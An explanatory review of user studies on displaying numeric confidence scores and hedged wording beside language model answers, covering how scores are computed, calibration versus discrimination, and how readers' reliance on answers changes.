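# User studies showing numeric confidence alongside language model answers

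## What a confidence score is and how to tell whether it helps a reader

A confidence score is a number shown with a language model's answer, usually between 0 and 100%, that is meant to express how likely the answer is to be correct. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can write just as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, so researchers have tried putting a number beside each answer. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups ran experiments to see how people use these numbers. The main question is whether the number made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the same text without it, or only made them more or less trusting of everything the model wrote.

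In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat, an openly available model from Meta, what the protein STARD10 does. The model answered in one clear sentence that the protein suppresses a signalling pathway called mTOR by inhibiting two protein complexes. STARD10 actually carries lipids (fats), but a reader who isn't a biochemist would see nothing in the sentence to suggest that it was wrong.

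Now suppose the same sentence appears with "62%" beside it. A student about to copy it into an essay might look it up first, which would be good. But the same student might also see 62% beside a true answer and discard it. It is also unclear what the 62% is a percentage of, because that depends on how the number was produced. There are three common methods.

### Three ways to make the number

The oldest method uses token likelihoods. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The likelihood of a token is the probability the model gave to the one it actually wrote. To get a single score for an answer of N tokens, one takes the logarithm of each likelihood, averages the logarithms and exponentiates the result:

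score = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N]

If an answer has four tokens with likelihoods 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, their logarithms are about −0.11, −0.22, −0.69 and −0.92. The average is −0.48, and exponentiating it gives 0.62, or 62%. Multiplying the four likelihoods would give 14%, and the product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so long answers would look doubtful just for being long. Averaging avoids this problem, although Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it has some empirical success but little theory behind it. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) apply the same arithmetic to the pieces of single words and then subtract the result from 1, so their readers see an uncertainty score instead of a confidence score.

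The average measures how predictable the wording was. Predictability is related to truth, but other things affect it too. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) give the example of a multiple-choice test with an extra option that is a synonym of an existing one. A reasonable model splits its probability between the two, so each gets a lower probability even though the model's knowledge of the subject hasn't changed. This problem occurs throughout free text, since "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all share the probability of a single answer.

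Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used two methods that avoid scoring the likelihood of an answer's wording. For multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, they took the model's likelihoods for A, B, C and D and rescaled them to sum to one. For short free answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and divided the likelihood of "true" by the combined likelihood of "true" and "false". This second score is still based on token likelihoods, but they are for the model's verdict on its answer.

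The simplest way to get a confidence score is to request one in the prompt. The model writes "Confidence: 90%", and the interface displays it. This method, called self-reported confidence, works with any chatbot, including those whose makers don't reveal token likelihoods. But the number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it isn't calculated from how often the model was right in the past. The benchmark in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* showed that the reliability of such scores depends strongly on how one asks for them. Models also tend to repeat a few high values, as *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) documents for scientific questions.

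It may even be wrong to read a self-reported confidence score as an estimate of correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and rate their confidence. In a separate step, each model saw its answer again and either passed it on to a user or replaced it with "I don't know". The self-reported score predicted this choice substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In most comparisons, token likelihoods did not predict the choice better than they predicted correctness. This suggests that a self-reported 62% is closer to a measure of how committed the model is to its answer than of how likely the answer is to be right.

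The last method is sampling agreement, which means asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and counting how often it gives the same answer. Answers count as the same if they match in meaning, so a second model compares them in pairs and groups two together if each implies the other. An answer's score is its group's share of all the samples. If ten out of sixteen samples name Paris, in whatever words, Paris gets 62.5%.

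For STARD10 the result would have been much lower. Farquhar and colleagues print three further samples, and each gives the protein a different job: one in cell movement, one in the recombination of chromosomes, and one in breaking down lipids. Only the last mentions the right molecule. Counting just those three and the original, the answer about mTOR accounts for one of the four answers. The grouping step can also go wrong. In another of their examples, the procedure treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service was launched, which made the model look unsure when it was not.

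Sampling agreement measures repeatability. Reading it as a probability of being right requires assuming that the spread of a model's answers reflects its uncertainty about the facts. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, state this assumption explicitly and note that most work on sampling leaves it unstated. The assumption fails when a model has learned a popular misconception, because the model will repeat it in all sixteen samples and score 100%. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is not meant to catch such errors. The score also depends on the sampling settings. Kapoor and colleagues point out that every answer gets 100% when the randomness is switched off.

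*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement should match accuracy anyway, at least for some models. Suppose that on a certain class of questions a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would improve the model's text predictions. Training should lead to such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell in advance roughly which answer it will give. The paper's experiments support this for base models, which have been trained only to predict text. But agreement no longer matched accuracy after further training by reinforcement learning to follow instructions, or when models reasoned step by step before answering. Chatbots in everyday use have generally had such further training, so the argument does not apply to them.

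A confidence score of 62% can mean the probability the model assigned to its wording, the confidence it stated when asked, or how often it gave the same answer across repeated attempts. The only way to find out whether 62% is also the success rate is to grade many answers with that score and see how many are correct.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score can pass that comparison in two ways. It has good calibration if it matches success rates, so that, for example, 70% of the answers scored 70% are right. It has good discrimination if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

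The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random. The AUC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (Papers often write AUROC for the same thing.)

The table imagines a model that answers 100 questions and gets 70 right, with three different scores attached to its answers.

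| Scores shown | How many of those answers are right | Calibrated? | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every answer | 70 of 100 | Yes | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 answers, 40% on the other 40 | 54 of 60, and 16 of 40 | Yes | 0.79 |
| 60% on 70 answers, 55% on the other 30 | 70 of 70, and 0 of 30 | No | 1.00 |

The score in the top row is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing among answers. Matta and colleagues show this for a standard measure of calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its share of correct answers. If every answer gets the model's overall accuracy as its score, all the answers fall into one bin, where the average score equals the share of correct answers, so the error is zero. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point with a fixed score of 60% in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*,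 and *CALIBER* (2026) gives this as a reason to report AUC alongside calibration error.

The score in the middle row is also calibrated, and it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In 62% of random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the 90% and the wrong one has the 40%. Another 34% of pairs are ties, and adding half of them gives 0.79. Unlike the top row's score, the bottom row's score has values that are badly off, but anyone who learned to read it could pick out every error.

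This also happens with real data. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares a small image-reading model's self-reported confidence with a score taken from inside the model for the same answers. On clean images the model was right 99% of the time and both scores were near the top of the scale, so they looked alike on a calibration chart. But for detecting errors, the self-reported score had an AUC of 0.49 and the internal score had an AUC of 0.92.

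Another weakness of calibration is that it depends on the questions used to measure it. Matta and colleagues point out that a score can be well calibrated over a whole benchmark but far off on one topic within it. Good average calibration doesn't help a reader who asks only about that topic.

Discrimination matters more than calibration here, because a reader has to decide whether to trust each answer. Published AUCs for discrimination on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, according to Yona and colleagues. Calibration is still somewhat useful. A reader who had assumed that the model was nearly always right learns from seeing 70% on every answer that it is less reliable than they thought, but this doesn't help them find the wrong answers.

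### How studies measure people

The same distinction applies to people, and the measures that researchers use differ in how well they respect it.

The most direct measure of how much people rely on the model is the agreement rate, the share of trials in which the person's final answer matches the model's. Researchers have to calculate it separately for right and wrong model answers. Agreement with wrong answers is overreliance, and disagreement with right answers is underreliance. The difference between the two agreement rates shows how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

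Agreement is a slightly imprecise measure of the model's influence, since a person may have known the answer already. Some experiments address this by having people answer both before and after seeing the model's answer. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance only over cases where the person's own answer differs from the model's, because when the two match, researchers can't tell which one the person followed.

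Final accuracy is the share of questions that people get right in the end. It is what users care about, but it depends on the model's accuracy, the person's knowledge and the person's judgement of the model, so a change in it can be hard to interpret.

Researchers can also ask people to rate the answers. Steyvers and colleagues had people state the probability that each answer was correct, and one can compute an AUC from those ratings just as from a model's scores. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it doesn't change if a confidence score makes people lower every rating by 20 points. However, a rating doesn't show whether someone would use the answer, since a person may rate an answer at 55% and use it anyway.

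Some studies also measure self-reported trust, typically on a scale from 1 to 5. Villavicencio and colleagues, for example, asked for it once, after all the questions, and measured agreement and accuracy on each trial. A trust rating is easy to collect, but one given at the end covers the whole system, so it cannot show whether readers treated correct answers differently from incorrect ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, describes trust as a broad impression and reliance as something people decide case by case. Neither more trust nor less is better in itself. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people with low trust reject more correct advice and people with high trust accept more incorrect advice. If that is right, a confidence score that lowers trust prevents some errors and causes others, and the trust rating alone does not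 show which effect is larger. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) concludes that a high or low trust rating cannot by itself establish good judgement.

Trust mostly follows behaviour, but not dependably enough for researchers to measure one in place of the other. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got no feedback relied on good and bad advisors alike, even though their ratings of those advisors showed some sensitivity to quality. A researcher who had collected only the ratings would have missed that this sensitivity did not affect people's choices.

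### Fewer acceptances, same gap

A score can easily look helpful. Suppose people are answering yes/no questions, so rejecting the model's answer means giving the opposite one. Without a score, they accept 80% of the model's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With a score, they become warier and accept 70% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones.

If q is the share of questions that the model gets right, then

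final accuracy = q × (acceptance of right answers) + (1 − q) × (1 − acceptance of wrong answers)

For q = 0.7 without a score this is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71.

| | Without a score | With a score |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 40% |
| Gap | 30 points | 30 points |
| Final accuracy if the model is right 70% of the time | 71% | 67% |
| Final accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | 65% | 65% |

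It would be true to say that the score cut overreliance by a fifth in this experiment, even though people got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the more accurate model, they end up worse off with the score. They would do better to accept every answer without reading it, which would make them right 70% of the time.

The reason is that right answers are more common than wrong ones, so a general rise in suspicion mostly affects right answers. Out of 100 questions, the score prevents three wrong acceptances and causes seven wrong rejections. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong acceptance does more than about two and a third times as much harm as a wrong rejection, as it sometimes might in medicine. But telling people to be more careful would have the same result. Acceptance of wrong answers would have to drop by more than 23 points, instead of ten, to offset the seven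 wrong rejections in overall accuracy.

When a model is right half the time, the losses and gains cancel, so final accuracy depends only on the gap (it is 50% plus half the gap). In experiments that use equal numbers of right and wrong answers, final accuracy is therefore a fair measure of discernment, but it doesn't show how much accuracy the same behaviour would lose with a better model.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, separate the two effects more formally using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish signals from noise. From the two acceptance rates they compute d′, which measures the ability to tell good advice from bad, and c, which measures the general tendency to accept advice and is negative when people lean towards acceptance. In the example, d′ is 0.84 without the score and 0.78 with it, while c moves from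 −0.42 to −0.14. By this measure, the ability to tell good advice from bad falls slightly, and nearly all of the change is in the general tendency to accept advice. Guo and colleagues make a similar distinction in terms of payoff. They measure people's losses relative to an ideally rational decision-maker, and separate the part due to relying too much or too little overall from the part due to relying on the wrong occasions.

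Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) report a result close to the example in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. They gave 400 people logic questions from a law-school admission test and photographs of jars of beans to count, with advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some people saw plain advice, while others saw it with a disclaimer, with the uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left for them to work out. These three interventions had the same aim as a confidence score, though none was a numeric score for the answer. They reduced overreliance but generally reduced useful reliance too. Only the disclaimer improved people's choices of when to follow the advice, and only on the logic questions.

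A score that discriminates between right and wrong answers could do better. In the middle row of the earlier table, 60 answers carry 90% and 40 answers carry 40%. A person who ignored the text, accepted everything at 90% and rejected everything at 40% would accept 77% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, a gap of 57 points, and reach a final accuracy of 78%. If every answer carries 70%, no such rule exists, and any gap must come from the text or from people's own knowledge. For the same reason, a less accurate system can sometimes help people more than a more accurate one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives conditions under which this happens when the less accurate system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones and the more accurate system's confidence does not.

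### What a decisive study needs

The comparison group has to see the same answers, word for word, without any score. This takes some care because asking a model for its confidence, or for reasoning that the confidence can refer to, may change what it writes, and people react to the writing. Villavicencio and colleagues handled this by fixing one response per question and showing it in every condition, adding or leaving out only the uncertainty display. It also helps to include a group that sees meaningless numbers. Kapoor and colleagues did this with scores drawn uniformly at random, which helps separate the effect of what a number conveys from the effect of having a number on the screen. This group does not replace the unscored one, since random numbers could themselves make people's decisions worse.

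The scores also have to be real, meaning that a model or a procedure applied to its output produced them for those answers. Researchers can invent scores, high for right answers and low for wrong ones, to test whether people can use good scores. But they learn little this way about the scores a chatbot could display, which may be nearly constant or high on the wrong answers that people find convincing.

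Finally, a study needs enough wrong answers. If a model is right 99% of the time, a hundred trials contain about one chance to observe overreliance, so experimenters select their questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions that spread out the model's confidence, which lowered the accuracy of their two multiple-choice models to 55% and 50%. Villavicencio and colleagues used four right and four wrong answers. Such mixes contain more errors than ordinary use, so the two agreement rates are more informative than final accuracy. Readers can put those rates into the formula above to estimate results on yes/no questions at other levels of model accuracy.

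Even a balanced study can be too small. Villavicencio and colleagues had 48 people in each condition, who together made 192 judgements of wrong answers and 192 of right ones. If acceptance rates are similar to those in the worked example and every judgement is independent, the difference between two conditions' gaps has a margin of error of about plus or minus 13 points. A score would have to widen the gap from 30 points to about 43 before a study of this size could be expected to distinguish the improvement from chance.

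## How people judge answers without a score: plain and hedged text

Without a confidence score, readers may still spot an error from a strange detail, a weak argument or a phrase such as "I think" in the text. A score is only worth showing if it helps beyond that. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people judge answers from the text alone. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2024 and had been published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by January 2025, when their university announced it (UC Irvine, 2025).

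### Plain explanations

In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States read a model's explanations of its answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Of these, 41 read explanations by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and 39 read explanations by Google's PaLM 2, both for multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that ranges from high-school to professional level. The other 42 judged short answers to trivia questions by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each person judged 40 answers, which covered the whole range of the model's confidence, but never saw that confidence. The prompt for these default explanations asked the model to explain its answer and did not specify a tone.

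The table gives the AUC of the model's internal confidence, which the researchers took from token likelihoods, and the AUC of people's estimates.

| Model and questions | Model's internal confidence | People reading default explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

All three groups performed closer to chance than to the model. So the models had usable information about their own errors, but their prose conveyed very little of it to people.

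Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons but tested neither. Developers train chatbots on people's preferences among responses, and people tend to prefer long and detailed ones, so the training may favour explanations that are more convincing than they should be. Alternatively, once a model has written an answer, it may add whatever text makes that answer look most likely, and such text sounds assertive.

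People's estimates were also too high on the multiple-choice questions. The calibration error was 0.26 for GPT-3.5's readers and 0.29 for PaLM 2's, compared with 0.10 and 0.15 for the models' own confidence. On trivia the two were close, at 0.17 for readers and 0.14 for the model. The difficulty of the questions the researchers selected explains little of the overestimation, because PaLM 2 was right on 50% of them and 51% of the whole benchmark, and its readers still had the largest error.

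These readers mostly didn't know the subjects. After each estimate, people in the multiple-choice groups also gave their own answer, and across both experiments they picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so overriding it made them slightly less accurate. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were hardly better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than people who rated it lower (AUCs of 0.600 and 0.579, with no good evidence of a real difference). Specialists might do much better, but the study did not recruit any. Its baseline is for lay readers outside their field, which is also where a confidence score would be most useful.

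### Matching the words to the model's confidence

The second experiment tested whether different wording could convey more of the model's confidence. Another 179 people judged answers to the same kinds of questions, but the researchers now told each model how sure to sound. The explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest had only the opening phrase and the answer, about nine words. Each question appeared in all nine versions, but each person saw only one version of any given question.

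People thought an answer more likely to be right when it came with a short explanation than with none, and more likely still when the explanation was long. But the hundred extra words didn't help them judge the answer. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare phrase, and the statistical test favoured no difference. In any experiment that adds material to an answer, the extra text can raise trust just by being there.

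The opening phrase had a strong effect too. People gave the lowest estimates after "I am not sure" and the highest after "I am sure", with all three models. However, the phrases had nothing to do with the model's actual confidence, so "I am sure" was just as likely to open an answer the model doubted. The researchers then asked what would have happened if the phrases had followed the model's confidence, p. They set two thresholds and chose the wording like this:

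- "I am not sure" if p is at or below the lower threshold
- "I am somewhat sure" if p is between the two
- "I am sure" if p is above the upper threshold

For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so the rule assigned "I am not sure" to a question with a p of 0.40. The researchers kept the estimates from people who had happened to see that version, dropped those from people who had seen the other two, and recalculated the AUCs and calibration errors.

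| Model | AUC, default text | AUC, matched wording | Share of AUC gap closed | Calibration error, default text | Calibration error, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 65% | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 35% | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.689 | 51% | 0.165 | 0.111 |

Using three stock phrases closed between a third and two thirds of the gap between people's AUC with default text and the AUC of the model's own confidence. Calibration also improved, and with GPT-4o the readers' calibration error was lower than the model's own error of 0.141.

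These figures may slightly overstate the method's benefit, because the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best combination of AUC and calibration error on the same data. Averaged over all the thresholds they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 was 0.649, which is still better than 0.589 but loses almost half of the improvement. The rule also discards about two thirds of the trials, which leaves each person with roughly 13 estimates. On the other hand, in most of what participants read, the wording didn't follow the model's confidence, so they had no chance to learn that the phrases meant something. People who did have that chance might rely on the phrases more, and the AUC could be higher than the simulation suggests.

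The prompts may also have changed more than the tone. One question was what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had chosen the right answer, A, their velocity. But when prompted to explain briefly why it was not sure, it wrote that the velocities might differ and ended by giving the correct answer as D. A reader might well have rated that explanation lower because of its bad argument rather than the words "not sure". To address this, the researchers ran a further experiment with 81 people, in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure. The AUCs with matched wording were 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2, so the improvement does not seem to depend on one way of prompting.

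Readers saw only words and never a confidence score, so these results are not evidence that displaying one works. The study does provide a stricter baseline for comparison. A percentage that beats an AUC of 0.59 isn't very impressive if a developer could reach roughly 0.65 to 0.69 by having the model say "I am not sure" at the right moments.

Although people judged the answers better with matched wording, those in the multiple-choice groups got no more questions right than before. Someone who learns that C is probably wrong still has to choose among A, B and D, and may as well stay with C if they can't. With a yes/no question, doubt about one answer is a reason to choose the other. Outside an experiment, people who doubt an answer can also look it up.

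### "I'm not sure, but…"

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes/no questions about medicine that most lay people could not answer. One group of 114 got no AI help. The other three groups saw responses presented as coming from a fictional search engine, "AI system A". The researchers had taken these responses almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong. Everyone could search the internet and follow any links in the responses they saw.

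The three groups with AI saw the same responses except for how some of them began. In one group, every response opened with a plain "Yes" or "No". In another, half opened with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". In the third, half opened with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems…".

People agreed with the plain responses 80.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for responses with first-person hedges and 77.6% for those with impersonal hedges. Final accuracy was 63.9% with plain responses, 72.8% with first-person hedges and 67.9% with impersonal ones. Both differences from plain responses were statistically significant for first-person hedges, and neither was for impersonal ones. The agreement rates for the system's right and wrong answers can be calculated from an exploratory analysis that separated the two.

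| | Plain responses | First-person hedges on half | Impersonal hedges on half | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right answers | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Agreement with wrong answers | 67.0% | 52.2% | 59.9% | 35.3% |
| Gap | 21.5 points | 38.0 points | 28.8 points | 42.6 points |

(People without AI never saw the system's answers, so their "agreement" is just how often they arrived at the same answer themselves.)

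Overreliance fell by 15 points in the first-person group and underreliance did not rise, which is not what a general rise in suspicion would produce. This is odd because the hedges contained no information. The researchers chose at random which responses to hedge, so right answers were as likely to be hedged as wrong ones, and a reader who rejected every hedged answer would have gained nothing.

The likely explanation is that people checked the answers themselves. In the first-person group, 34% said they had based their final answer on their own internet search when the response was hedged, compared with 23% when it was not. Some wrote that the system's uncertainty had prompted them to open the links or search on Google. If this explanation is right, the hedge reminded people to check, and checking separated right answers from wrong ones. The group without AI fits this explanation, since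 93% of them searched and they had the widest gap.

The comparison of hedged and unhedged responses within each group is less encouraging. In the impersonal group, a hedge cut agreement with wrong answers from 67% to 52%, but it also cut agreement with right answers from 95% to 83%, so the gap between the two widened by only three or four points. In the first-person group, it widened by about five. Most of the first-person group's advantage over the plain group must therefore come from something other than people's reactions to individual hedges. Part of it appears on unhedged responses, where the first-person group agreed with 56% of wrong answers and the plain group with 67%. Perhaps seeing an occasional "I'm not sure" makes people more careful with everything the system writes. With about a hundred people per group and only four wrong answers, chance could also explain some of the difference.

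The evidence that "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear" affect people differently is weaker than it may look. Each hedged group was compared with plain responses, and only one of those comparisons was significant. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups with each other, neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly. Only people's willingness to use the system did, at 2.91 out of 5 after first-person hedges and 3.36 after impersonal ones. The pronoun could plausibly matter because it affects what people blame for the uncertainty. Asked why the system had expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group pointed to limitations of the system itself, compared with 7% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question.

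The group without AI was also the most accurate, at 74.2%, but that is because the system was wrong half the time. If the system had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the table, the formula from the previous section would give a final accuracy of 83% with plain responses, 86% with first-person hedges and 77% without AI. The hedges would still help, but by three points instead of nine. Accepting every answer would give a higher accuracy than any of these, 90%.

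In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), where an AI system suggested moves, hedged wording also lowered acceptance of wrong moves by about 21 percentage points, though this result was only just statistically significant. The hedging made the system seem 27 points less confident.

### Hedging where there is nothing to check

If the hedges were useful because people checked the answers, they should help less when people can't check. A study of the word-guessing game Codenames is consistent with this. Xu, Song and Lee (2025) had 156 people play with help from a language model that expressed high, medium or low uncertainty. The medium version, which was plain text without any "It could be…" or "I'm sure that…", did best on trust, satisfaction and performance, whether or not the advice was accurate. Players couldn't look up a guess, and because each saw only one level of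 uncertainty, the hedges could not have helped them tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Something similar applies to the reasoning that many models now display with their answers. *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed 68 people the answers to six factual questions, each with a step-by-step rationale. Half the rationales contained a deliberate error. Some ended with a sentence such as "I am confident in my reasoning", some with "I am not fully sure about my thinking process", and some with neither. As in the medical study, these sentences were unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound.

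| | Sentence expressing certainty | No such sentence | Sentence expressing doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the answer | 96% | 91% | 84% |
| Trust in the information (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.97 | 3.75 |
| Confidence in own decision (1–7) | 5.96 | 5.59 | 5.31 |

Every result moves in the direction of the added sentence about certainty. Each version's acceptance rate is based on 136 decisions, so the drop from 91% to 84% is about ten decisions. It also isn't clear that people were right to reject those answers. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the model correctly answers that Miami is not on the West Coast, and the flawed rationale reaches that same answer after placing Miami in California. Someone who rejected that answer because the model sounded hesitant would have been wrong. People did notice the errors to some extent, accepting 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of answers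 with flawed reasoning. But changing the sentence about certainty from one extreme to the other moved acceptance by 12 points, more than the quality of the reasoning did.

Readers respond readily to words about confidence, whether or not the words are justified. Wording is therefore a powerful way to convey a model's confidence when that confidence is informative, as in the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues. But a badly matched phrase can do real harm, and there is no reason to expect a badly matched number to be safer.

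### What does "possible" mean?

The standard objection to hedged text is that people disagree about what the phrases mean. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable Sonia thought the event was. They tested 14 phrases in statements that readers could not verify, to limit the influence of people's own opinions. The most common estimate for each phrase rose as the phrases became more confident. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) lists these estimates as 95% for "almost certain", 80% for "likely", 60% for "possible" and 25% for "unlikely".

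But a group's typical reading of a phrase may be a poor guide to what any one person understands. Belem and colleagues note that earlier studies found individuals varied considerably, even when the group showed a consistent pattern. However, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five phrases, from "very likely" through "possible" to "very unlikely", that people read similarly enough for doctors and intelligence analysts to use them in standard scales.

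How much it matters that readers interpret a hedge differently depends on what the hedge is for. Suppose one reader takes "somewhat sure" to mean 55% and another takes it to mean 80%. The AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, so neither reader's AUC suffers as long as both put the phrase above "not sure" and below "sure". Steyvers and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each person, so the improvement in discrimination they found holds even if people disagree a good deal about what the phrases mean. Their participants did disagree somewhat. When the researchers compared people's average estimates for the nine versions of an explanation, the typical correlation between two people was about 0.55 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.34 on trivia.

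The disagreement does more damage when people have to act. If both readers look up any answer that seems less than 70% likely to be right, the first will check every "somewhat sure" answer and the second will check none. A developer can't fix this by choosing better thresholds, because no single threshold suits both readers. Three phrases also make a coarse scale. Under the rule for GPT-3.5, answers at 30% and 60% would both open with "I am not sure", although the second is twice as likely to be right if the model's confidence is well calibrated. A percentage would distinguish the two answers and give both readers the same figure, even if they still differ over whether 60% is good enough to act on.

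## Bets on a question-answering system that shows its confidence

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) ran an early betting experiment with percentages beside answers, reported in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*. They recruited 297 people online and told them they would be evaluating a question-answering system. Each person worked through about 60 questions, for a total of 17,863 trials. On each trial, they saw a question, the system's answer and a confidence score. They judged whether the answer was right, bet between 0 and 10 cents on that judgement, and then learned whether they were correct and won or lost the bet.

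In Dhuliawala and colleagues' sample trial, the question is which painting was discovered in a hidden vault in 2020. The system's answer is "The Forgotten Masterpiece" by Michael Chen, with a confidence score of 91%. The participant judges the answer correct, bets 8 cents and wins 8 cents.

The painting is made up. The researchers had ChatGPT invent trivia and maths questions that sound answerable but aren't. Each had two plausible answers, one of which counted as correct. The researchers had first tried real questions, but some participants looked up the answers to win more money. Nobody could know or look up the answers to invented questions, so the confidence score was nearly the only cue. The instructions also told people to use it. A session took 6.7 minutes on average, or about seven seconds per question.

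### Reliable and misleading scores

A program simulated the system. For each question, it first decided whether the answer would be right and then drew a score at random from a fixed range.

| Type of score | Answers that are right | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 70% | 45–85% | 20–55% |
| Misleadingly high | None | – | 70–100% |
| Misleadingly low | All | 10–40% | – |

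(Under these rules no right answer scores above 85%, so the 91% in the sample trial is only an illustration.)

Dhuliawala and colleagues call the reliable scores calibrated, but they are not calibrated in the usual sense. An answer scored 60% is always right, an answer scored 30% is always wrong, and an answer scored 50% is right about two thirds of the time. On average the score differs from the success rate by about 27 percentage points. (The paper prints the calibration error as 0.29%, which is probably meant to be 0.29.)

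The reliable scores separate correct answers from incorrect ones very well, with an AUC of about 0.96. A person who accepted every answer scored 45% or more and rejected the rest would judge 91% of answers correctly. Someone who took the percentages at face value and rejected everything below 50% would judge 87% correctly, and someone who accepted every answer would judge 70% correctly.

A control group of 39 people saw reliable scores throughout. The other groups saw ten reliable scores, then a run of misleading ones, then reliable ones until the end. In the main comparison, the run's five scores were all misleadingly high for one group of 30 people and all misleadingly low for another group of 40. Four more groups saw one, three, seven or nine misleadingly high scores. The last two groups saw a mix of trivia and maths questions, with misleading scores on only one of the two types.

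### Why bets?

The researchers measured trust by the size of the bet because they wanted people to think hard about each answer, and they considered it inadequate simply to ask paid online participants how confident they were. They also cited *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) as evidence that what people report differs from how they behave. In that study, people labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, first alone and then again with a classifier's labels in view. The trust they reported in a questionnaire did not match how often they switched to a wrong label because the classifier gave it.

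A bet has consequences that a rating lacks, but it is hard to translate into a degree of belief. Suppose a person thinks their judgement has a probability p of being right and bets b cents on it. Their expected winnings are

p × b − (1 − p) × b = (2p − 1) × b

Expected winnings grow with b whenever p is above 0.5, so a person who only wanted to maximise them would bet the full 10 cents whether they were 55% or 95% sure. A bet of 6 cents therefore reflects the person's caution about losing money as well as their belief, and can't be read as 60% confidence.

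Caution alone can change how people bet. In *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, Fleming and Dolan (2010) had 13 people judge whether a briefly flashed string of letters was a word and then bet either 50p or a higher amount. When the researchers raised the higher amount from £1 to £10, people chose it less often after correct judgements, although they recognised the words just as well. This effect is probably weaker with stakes of a few cents, but it could still differ from person to person.

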